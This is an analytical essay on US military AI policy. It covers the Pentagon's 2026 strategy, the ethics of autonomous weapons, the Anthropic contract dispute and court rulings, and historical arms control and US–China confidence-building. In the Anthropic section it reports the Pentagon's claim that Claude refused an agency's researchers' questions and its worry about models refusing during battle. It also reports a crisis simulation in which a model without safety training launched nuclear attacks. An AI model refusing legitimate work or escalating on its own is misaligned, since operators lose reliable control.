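Hegseth wrote in the January strategy that the Pentagon must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no estimate of either. Alignment is how well an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.

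The risk of delay depends on what happens during the delay. If engineers spend a month testing a targeting system and war begins that month, troops fight without it, but if no war comes for three years, the delay does almost no harm unless China notices the gap and is tempted to attack. Acting "as if we were at war" assumes that each month of delay is a month of fighting, and so presupposes that delay is dangerous.

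The risk of imperfect alignment varies even more with how a system is used. Making up a reference in an office memo is embarrassing, but mistaking a ferry for a landing ship could kill hundreds of people. The strategy covers both kinds of system, since it governs GenAI.mil as well as the AI agents meant to help commanders at every stage up to a strike. Unlike one nervous soldier's mistake, a hidden flaw in a model can be repeated in every unit that uses it. The comparison also assumes that fielding a badly aligned system early is still an advantage, which it isn't if the system fires on its own side.

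The Pentagon may still be right to run tests even if Hegseth is right that the risk of delay is larger. The decision depends on how much harm one more month of testing would prevent and how much the delay would cause. Suppose an untested system has a 16 percent chance of a serious fault, each month of testing halves that chance, a fault would do 100 points of harm, and each month of delay does 3 points of harm.

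| Months of testing | Expected harm from faults | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Two months of testing is best. At that point delay does more harm than the remaining faults, as Hegseth claims, but fielding the system untested would raise the total harm from 10 to 16. Skipping testing would be right only if a month of delay did more than 8 units of harm. That might be true of a drone jammer for troops under attack, but hardly of software for planning a campaign that nobody has ordered.

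Hegseth's sentence makes more sense as a complaint about bureaucracy. Large organizations blame officials for approving a faulty system but not for taking a year to decide. His October policy offers a sensible remedy: reuse earlier test results and repeat a safety review only if "a material change creates a new risk". But the January strategy lists testing and certification among the policies that can become "blockers". A new model is also a material change, so a force that met the strategy's 30-day target for adopting new models would have to either conduct a new review every few weeks or count very few changes as material.

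### "Any lawful use" and responsible AI

The strategy also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which would stop suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), written to advise contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects tension between this language and the safety limits that AI companies normally place on their products. It suggests that some companies may need a separate product for the Pentagon.

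The best argument for the "any lawful use" rule is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change a law, but neither can vote out the head of a software company. A commander also needs to know before an operation what a tool will do. But there is little law on some of the most important uses, and in some cases none yet, so the rule does little to restrict them. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and the United States helped prevent one in Geneva.

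The strategy's section "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" orders the department to avoid models whose "ideological 'tuning'" makes them less truthful, and to use models free of restrictions on lawful military uses. Truthfulness matters because a planner needs to know when a campaign is going badly. But the 2020 principles were mostly about whether a system works and whether people can trace its decisions and stop it. The strategy neither repeals nor names those principles, and the 2023 directive on autonomy refers to them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the January order as implying that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

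"Equitable" is probably the principle most at risk, because the strategy is hostile to diversity programmes. In 2020 it meant reducing unintended bias, which can cause military errors. A system trained on pictures of one country's soldiers may mistake another country's farmers for fighters. The word "tuning" is also broad, since companies use similar training to make a model truthful and to make it refuse dangerous requests. In Rivera's crisis simulations, most of the nuclear attacks came from a model without the usual safety training.

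### The moral case for superiority

Supporters of military AI also make moral arguments. A person may choose to die rather than do wrong, but a government that leaves its country undefended makes that choice for millions of people who may disagree. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and on this view a leader who turns down a weapon that would deter an invasion shares the blame if the invasion comes. The argument is strong, but it supports whatever protects people best, and drones on Taiwan's beaches might deter an attack better than a general lead in AI would.

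Better weapons may also make fewer mistakes. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could behave better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. A robot need not shoot first to save its own life, so it can wait to see whether someone is armed. Robert Work, then vice chair of the NSCAI, argued in January 2021 that autonomous weapons might misidentify fewer targets than people do, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

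Work is careful to call the claim that autonomous weapons spare civilians a hypothesis. Hypotheses need tests, so his imperative is a reason to spend more time on the testing that the January strategy treats as a possible obstacle. His argument also has limits as a case for superiority, because if autonomous weapons do spare civilians, their owner should want its rivals to have equally accurate ones.

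A lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths. If an army makes 1,000 strikes and 4 percent hit the wrong target, it makes 40 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army strike three times as often, it makes 60. According to the April doctrine, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". But a faster war may also be shorter, which could reduce the total.

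### Dignity, accountability and easier wars

Many opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights investigator, argued in 2013 that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, and that letting it decide who dies treats people as objects. Defenders of the weapons reply that an artillery shell fired from 20 miles away has no such understanding either, and that victims would surely rather live than have a human decide to kill them. Opponents can answer that a person chose the shell's target and could have refused.

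The objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity is hardest to defend when they would kill fewer civilians than human forces. If an autonomous force would kill 60 civilians in a campaign and a human force 100, anyone who treats dignity as a limit has to accept 40 more deaths. Some would, just as many people would reject a justice system that let software pass sentence, even if it convicted fewer innocent defendants. The objection is weaker for weapons that attack missiles or empty ships, and the Red Cross's proposal in Geneva reflects this by singling out weapons that target people.

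Accountability is a more practical worry. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon, because the programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. The Pentagon opened an investigation after the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children, NDTV reports. Investigators can ask an officer what he saw and why he went ahead, but a model's explanation of its choice may not give the real reason.

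The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for every weapon they use, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for its bite. That reasoning depends on the commander knowing how the weapon tends to behave, so it works badly for a model that the supplier replaced last month, which is another reason not to hurry the reviews.

Autonomous weapons could also make wars easier to start, because fewer of a state's own soldiers would die in them. This is a new version of Bacevich's fear about strength, and the studies that Lin-Greenberg cites support it, since they found Americans more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. But armour and field hospitals also reduce deaths among a state's soldiers, and nobody wants to ban them. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser argued that a state has a duty not to expose its soldiers to risks it could avoid.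 If protecting soldiers makes unjust wars more tempting, the remedy might be stricter control by legislatures. It is doubtful that this would work, because Congress has rarely stopped a president from using drones.

### Lessons from nuclear deterrence

Moral philosophers and theologians faced an older form of this problem in the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence seemed to prevent war, but it did so by threatening to kill millions of civilians. Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, asked his readers to imagine a city that ended road deaths by tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. Drivers would be very careful, but the method would still be wrong. Ramsey still looked for a form of deterrence he could defend. He thought a state could aim only at military targets and still deter an enemy, who would fear the destruction those attacks would bring to nearby cities.

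Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed an exception to the rule against killing civilians. In a *supreme emergency*, when a community faces a danger that is both imminent and monstrous, its leaders may have to do what is normally forbidden. He thought Britain was in that position when it began bombing German cities and had little else to fight with, but not in 1945, when it burned Dresden with the war nearly won. He argued that nuclear weapons had made the emergency permanent, and that deterrence was tolerable only because states had no other protection, so they were obliged to look for an alternative.

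The American Catholic bishops reached a similar position in their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*. They gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", provided that its only purpose was to prevent others from using nuclear weapons and that it was a step towards disarmament. Of the older writings, this one bears most directly on "peace through strength", because the bishops accepted an arsenal large enough to deter but rejected the search for nuclear superiority.

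These arguments apply less strongly to military AI in one respect. Deterrence by denial avoids the wrong that troubled Ramsey, because a drone that threatens troopships threatens soldiers rather than civilians. But while nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody fires, armed forces already use AI in war, so AI's effects on civilians are no longer hypothetical. The January strategy also fits Walzer's test poorly, because being a few months behind in a race is not an imminent catastrophe, and officials who act every day as if they were at war make the exception routine. The strategy claims no exception from the law, as a defender could point out, but it uses the language of emergency to relax safeguards that go beyond the legal minimum.

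The Catholic Church has since become stricter. Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017 and said in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV criticized leaders for handing decisions about life and death to machines. He called this a betrayal of the humanist principles that protect every civilization. He also rejected deterrence because it bases relations between nations on fear. Leo thus treats human control as a limit that no military advantage can outweigh. His message offers little guidance to a government that sees an invasion fleet assembling across the strait.

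### The Anthropic dispute: the reasons on each side

A dispute over two sentences in a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested these ideas in practice. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to court filings cited in NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban*. Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions, according to New York Times reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. It eventually kept only the two on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "all lawful uses".

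*Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business* (Gold, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying the department would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" and put troops at risk. The Pentagon also argued that rules already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon later told a court that Claude had refused to answer questions from one agency's researchers and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. People could die if a model refused a request during a battle.

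Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He said in February that present models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. That reasoning treats the restriction as a sacrifice worth making for now. His position on surveillance was closer to a fixed limit. The government can lawfully buy records of where Americans go and what they read online, and AI could combine them into a profile of anyone. He told CBS News that crossing the two lines would be "contrary to American values" (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

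The Pentagon's claim that these uses were already forbidden doesn't fit its refusal to put the prohibition in the contract. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them, and three months later Trump ordered the directive rewritten. A contract clause would have kept the restriction in place even if the policy changed. Anthropic valued the clause for that reason, and the Pentagon found it unacceptable because it wants such decisions to remain with elected leaders and their officials. The Pentagon has a serious case about who should decide. Its worry about refusals is also reasonable, but it applies more to models that refuse unpredictably than to two exclusions known in advance.

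### The ban on Claude and its exceptions

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. She allowed exemptions only for critical work with no alternative. CBS News reported that American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran at the time.

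In mid-July several large defence contractors received a letter from the Air Force ordering them to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control-system software by 1 September. About a month later they learned that they didn't have to comply immediately, though the litigation could change the guidance again. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. It tried the model on American military networks and used it to search for flaws in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Hindustan Times reports that a recently departed senior official compared a complete halt to "unilateral disarmament".

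Cameron Stanley used the same words in September against people who want to slow AI down. Those words also fit the government's own ban, which would have taken a leading cyber tool from American forces to avoid two restrictions that, by the Pentagon's account, blocked nothing it meant to do. The Pentagon could reply that accepting the loss once is worthwhile, because if one supplier wins such terms, the others will ask for them too. That position is coherent, but it accepts a military disadvantage for the sake of a principle, which is what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of demanding.

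After an appeal court ruled in its favour in September, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The NSA is part of the department, but the announcement didn't make clear whether the Mythos experiments had ended.

### The court cases

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation under the law covering sabotage by an adversary "illegal and baseless". She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the government's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports. Her injunction against that designation remains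 in force.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found that the Pentagon had acted because the contract talks failed, not to punish speech. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

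The majority's reasoning applies well beyond Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, so Claude's training alone was enough to justify the designation. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The law firm, which criticizes the ruling, asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

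On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). Panetta's group supports the request, as do Catholic theologians who consider the company's position consistent with Church teaching. A think tank aligned with Trump opposes the request and cites Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

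On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse a rehearing, saying the case raises no broad legal question. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree to one, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the judges decide, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but the contractors may still use Claude for everything else.

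## Can a state build up and negotiate limits at the same time?

A government that resists limits on its own forces may still want limits on a rival's, and it usually has to give something in return. The last premise of the security case is that no middle course does better than superiority. That premise would be false if a state could build up its forces and then trade some of them for limits worth more than the forces it gave up. Governments have tried this several times, with mixed results.

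### Negotiating from strength

The argument has four steps.

1. A state builds up its forces until its rival expects to do badly in an unlimited race.
2. The rival becomes willing to accept limits that it would otherwise refuse.
3. The leader gives up part of its lead in return for limits that it values more.
4. Both keep the agreement because each does better than it would by racing.

The third step is the weakest because a state has the least reason to negotiate away its lead while it is ahead, and it has little left to offer once the lead is gone.

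Suppose two states are competing for influence worth 100 points, and a race would cost each of them 10. If both expect the leader to end up with 70 and its rival with 30, racing is worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the rival. Both would gain 10 by agreeing to the same split without the race, so the lead makes the agreement unequal but doesn't prevent it.

Optimism prevents a deal. If the leader expects to end up with 80 of the 100 points by racing, it will want at least 70 from any deal, because racing would use up 10. If the rival expects to catch up and take 50, it will want at least 40 for the same reason. Those demands add up to 110, so both sides race and each loses 10 points.

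Washington and Beijing may be in this position now. In November, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, The Straits Times reports. But Beijing is steering buyers towards domestic suppliers, so an American offer of better chips in exchange for limits on military AI might not tempt it.

### Four attempts

| Case | Who led | What was on the table | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
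| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, the only nuclear power | American bombs for international control of nuclear work | No deal; a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain in ships, the United States in its capacity to build more | Planned American ships and Pacific fortifications for a fixed ratio of battleships | Battleship limits until the end of 1936; a race in cruisers |
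| Multiple-warhead missiles, about 1970 | The United States | Two bans, each unacceptable to the other side | No limit; Soviet copies within about five years |
| NATO's dual-track decision, 1979 | The Soviet Union, in intermediate-range missiles | New NATO missiles for Soviet ones | A treaty in 1987 that abolished both |

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, Truman's representative at the United Nations, offered to hand America's atomic bombs to an international authority. The authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. But the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying the bombs first and setting up controls afterward. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

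Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By contrast, they think the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. The failure is also consistent with both sides being optimistic about their future strength, since the Americans expected their monopoly to last for years and Stalin was already working to end it.

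The Washington Naval Treaty shows that a leading state can trade away some of its advantage for limits on its rivals. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 large warships, half of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. Congress was reluctant to pay for the unfinished ships, so the United States might never have had the lead that Hughes offered to give up. Japan accepted a smaller fleet after Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. A weaker state can therefore accept inferiority if it gets something in return, though many Japanese officers never accepted it. The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, and the navies built more of them.

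Around 1970 the United States had a clearer lead that it could have traded for limits, but it kept the lead. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on such missiles that required inspectors on Soviet territory, which Moscow was bound to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that still allowed flight tests, which would have let it catch up. American forces began fielding the missiles that June. The 1972 agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of launchers but not warheads, and by about 1975 the Soviet Union was fielding multiple-warhead missiles of its own.

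Putting multiple warheads on each missile makes a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use its whole force to destroy 500 silos. With ten per missile, 200 missiles could destroy all 1,000, and the attacker would have 800 left. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, so by the late 1970s Americans worried about the safety of their own silos. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads.

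A ban might have failed anyway, but the case should worry anyone who wants to keep an American lead in military software. If Chinese engineers copied American targeting software, China's factories might put it into more drones than America's could, just as Soviet engineers put more warheads on bigger missiles. The best time for a limit also passed quickly. Outsiders could observe flight tests, but once those ended, they could not see how many warheads a missile in its silo carried.

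### Why did the Soviet Union agree in 1987?

Advocates of negotiating from strength usually cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began fielding the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. Reagan proposed in 1981 to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this class. Soviet negotiators refused, then walked out in November 1983 when the first American missiles arrived. Four years later Gorbachev signed a treaty close to Reagan's original offer, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

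One explanation is that Western pressure worked. Moscow rejected the offer when NATO's missiles were only planned and accepted it after they were deployed. The missiles also gave Gorbachev a reason to agree, since removing them would make Soviet territory safer.

The other explanation is that Soviet policy changed because the leader did. The missiles had been arriving for more than a year when Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and his predecessors had conceded nothing. He inherited an economy that had almost stopped growing, and the price of oil, the country's main export, fell from $30 a barrel in November 1985 to $12 the following March. He wanted to move money from the armed forces to civilian industry. He also made concessions that NATO's missiles can't explain, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan.

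Neither explanation is enough on its own. If pressure had been enough, the Soviet Union should have given way before 1985, and Gorbachev would not have needed to insist that the American missiles go too if his change of policy alone explained the outcome. Most likely, NATO's build-up determined what the two sides could trade, and Gorbachev decided to trade it. A government can plan a build-up, but it has to wait for its rival to decide to trade.

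Waiting for an agreement was also dangerous. Soviet leaders feared that the new Pershing missiles could strike their command posts within about ten minutes, and in November 1983 some of them apparently suspected that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

The treaty is better evidence for matching a rival than for superiority, because NATO was behind in this class of missile and built up to close the gap. In 1922 the United States traded away ships that it might not have finished, and in 1946 and 1970 the side that already had a lead kept it. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but in none of them did a state trade away a lead that it already had and expected to keep.

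### When limits on weapons have held

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, to find out why some last. They concluded that a limit must be both desirable and feasible. It is desirable when a weapon's military value is low compared with its "horribleness", meaning cruel injuries, harm to civilians or a threat to stability. It is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can obey it in wartime, each side can see whether others do, and few states need to agree.

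Military value matters most in whether states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but states have kept them because nothing else does what they do. Gas has some value, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but most states have decided that this isn't worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation. The ban on blinding lasers held partly because armies could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

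A clear prohibition usually lasts better than a rule that allows a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, states tried to limit what submarines and bombers could attack, but they widened their targets in wartime. Complicated rules have worked mainly in treaties between Washington and Moscow, which needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* also finds that it makes almost no difference whether an agreement is legally binding. The two superpowers, for example, held back from anti-satellite weapons for a time without a formal agreement.

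These conditions come from the researchers' reading of the cases, and many of the successful bans covered weapons that few armies wanted, so it is hard to tell how much a clear rule helps when the weapon is valuable. Even so, the conditions are more useful for AI than a general argument about whether arms control works. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise to use "no AI" with a promise in the late nineteenth century to use no industrial technology in war, which nobody could have kept. States did restrict some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, so limits on particular uses of AI may be possible.

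The table applies the conditions to limits now under discussion. The ratings are rough.

| Limit | Military value given up | Is the line clear? | Can a rival see a breach? | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Low | Fairly | No | Nine |
| Human approval of "major" operations | Low | No | Seldom | Two, to begin with |
| A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | High | Depends on the definition | Seldom | Dozens |
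| A cap on very large training runs | High, if AI is as decisive as leaders say | Yes, if it limits computing | Partly | A few |

Only the nuclear pledge both requires little sacrifice and sets a fairly clear line. The understanding on major operations resembles the failed rules for submarines, because commanders would have to judge during a war whether an operation was major. The finding about legal status supports the Trump administration's preference for understandings over treaties. But an informal limit needs to be clear, and this one is unclear because it is unwritten and Bessent has described it in two different ways.

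Fear of retaliation in kind often keeps a limit in place during a war. Hitler held back from bombing British cities at first because he expected Britain to retaliate. Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale during the war but never used it against a power that could have retaliated with gas. This is a problem for the idea of gaining superiority first and negotiating limits afterwards, because a state so far ahead that its rival can't retaliate in kind has less reason to respect the limits.

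However, Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. This supports Aschenbrenner's hope that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety. A near-equal balance may therefore help states keep limits but make the period before they agree on them more dangerous.

### Confidence-building measures

The United States and China have so far agreed on a new dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits. These measures would not slow either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they would not be verified or enforced. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. She thinks such steps could reduce secrecy and make accidental escalation less likely.

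Someone who wants American superiority can accept all of these measures without giving up any of it. An analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) even argues that talking about military AI lets the United States signal strength. But the measures don't show that the two rivals could agree on limits.

#### Notifying each other of incidents

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* has an American author, Melanie Sisson, and a Chinese one, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He worries that automated cyber defences could start an accidental exchange, much as Altmann and Sauer feared with drone swarms. With a hotline, a government could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The call wouldn't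 prove this, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could also call it an accident, but it might persuade the other side to wait and investigate.

The record of such hotlines is poor. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes six tense episodes between 1999 and 2023, and American officials got a prompt and useful hearing in only one. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. China's defence minister refused a call about the balloon that American forces shot down in 2023. The exception was in 2020, when General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to provoke a crisis before the election.

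Suppose the two countries have two serious AI incidents a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of leading one side to wrongly believe it is under attack. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Now suppose a hotline prevents the mistake whenever China answers. If China answered one time in six, the chance would fall to 57 percent. If it answered five times in six, the chance would fall to about 15 percent. The incident rates are invented, but the comparison shows that China's willingness to answer matters much more than the equipment.

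Chinese leaders are reluctant to use hotlines, partly because some of them think hotlines encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast. Officials below the top leadership also have little authority to talk to foreigners. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that the Cold War superpowers were roughly equal, while China is militarily weaker than the United States and can't safely be as open. If he is right, a larger American lead would make these channels harder to use.

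Better design could solve some of these problems. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the existing military line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too slow for incidents involving software. Freeman and McFarland discuss a text-based line that would let a junior officer acknowledge a message without having to answer it. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings, modelled on a 1998 maritime agreement, to agree on definitions, set notification procedures and review past incidents. The reviews may be the most realistic part, since China has usually been willing to talk once a crisis is over.

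US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

#### Human control of nuclear decisions

Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge to keep humans in control owed little to bargaining from strength. A few months earlier, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) had argued that such a pledge had little appeal for Beijing as a bargaining point, because the United States had already made that promise in 2022 and China didn't need to offer anything in return. Xi agreed anyway, so two rivals can sometimes adopt the same limit without either trading anything for it.

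The next step could be to include more countries or more kinds of decision. A proposal published in Breaking Defense (2025) would extend the pledge to other nuclear powers. Britain and France could join fairly easily because they have already made similar statements. Sisson wants a human to authorize any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. That would remove one way for a malfunctioning program to look like the start of a nuclear war. It would also be a bigger concession than the 2024 pledge, because it would restrict hacking tools whose main advantage may be speed.

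Both ideas depend on what "human control" means. Jiang wants a shared definition, so that the two governments can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. They don't have one yet. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, unofficial talks had failed to produce an agreed glossary and American officials didn't use the Chinese side's term, "meaningful human control".

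#### Sharing methods of testing

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that technical experts from the two governments should meet regularly to compare methods, rather than negotiate a deal in which each side gives something up. It proposes leaving red lines and restrictions on releases until the two sides have built some trust. Neither side would have to trade away a lead, which is the weak step in negotiating from strength.

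Cooperation on AI safety could still reveal secrets. According to Hatz, a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing complex technology took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI tests pose the same difficulty, since a test of how well a model breaks into networks can also help engineers train a model to do this better. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, suggests starting with the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, where both governments would lose from an attack and neither would have to discuss its own weapons.

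#### What the measures leave untouched

All these steps aim to prevent wars that nobody wants. A hotline would not change what a government expected to gain from an invasion, and shared tests would not make China less afraid of losing its nuclear deterrent or stop either country from building drones. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, another contribution from Tsinghua, argues that confidence-building itself requires the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma, which would imply that the measures will be least effective during intense rivalry, when they are most needed.

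They might still lead to limits later. Scharre and Lamberth found that successful agreements often build on earlier ones. American and Soviet leaders set up a hotline in 1963, but they didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972. At the same pace, limits on military AI that grew out of this year's incident channel would arrive in 2035.
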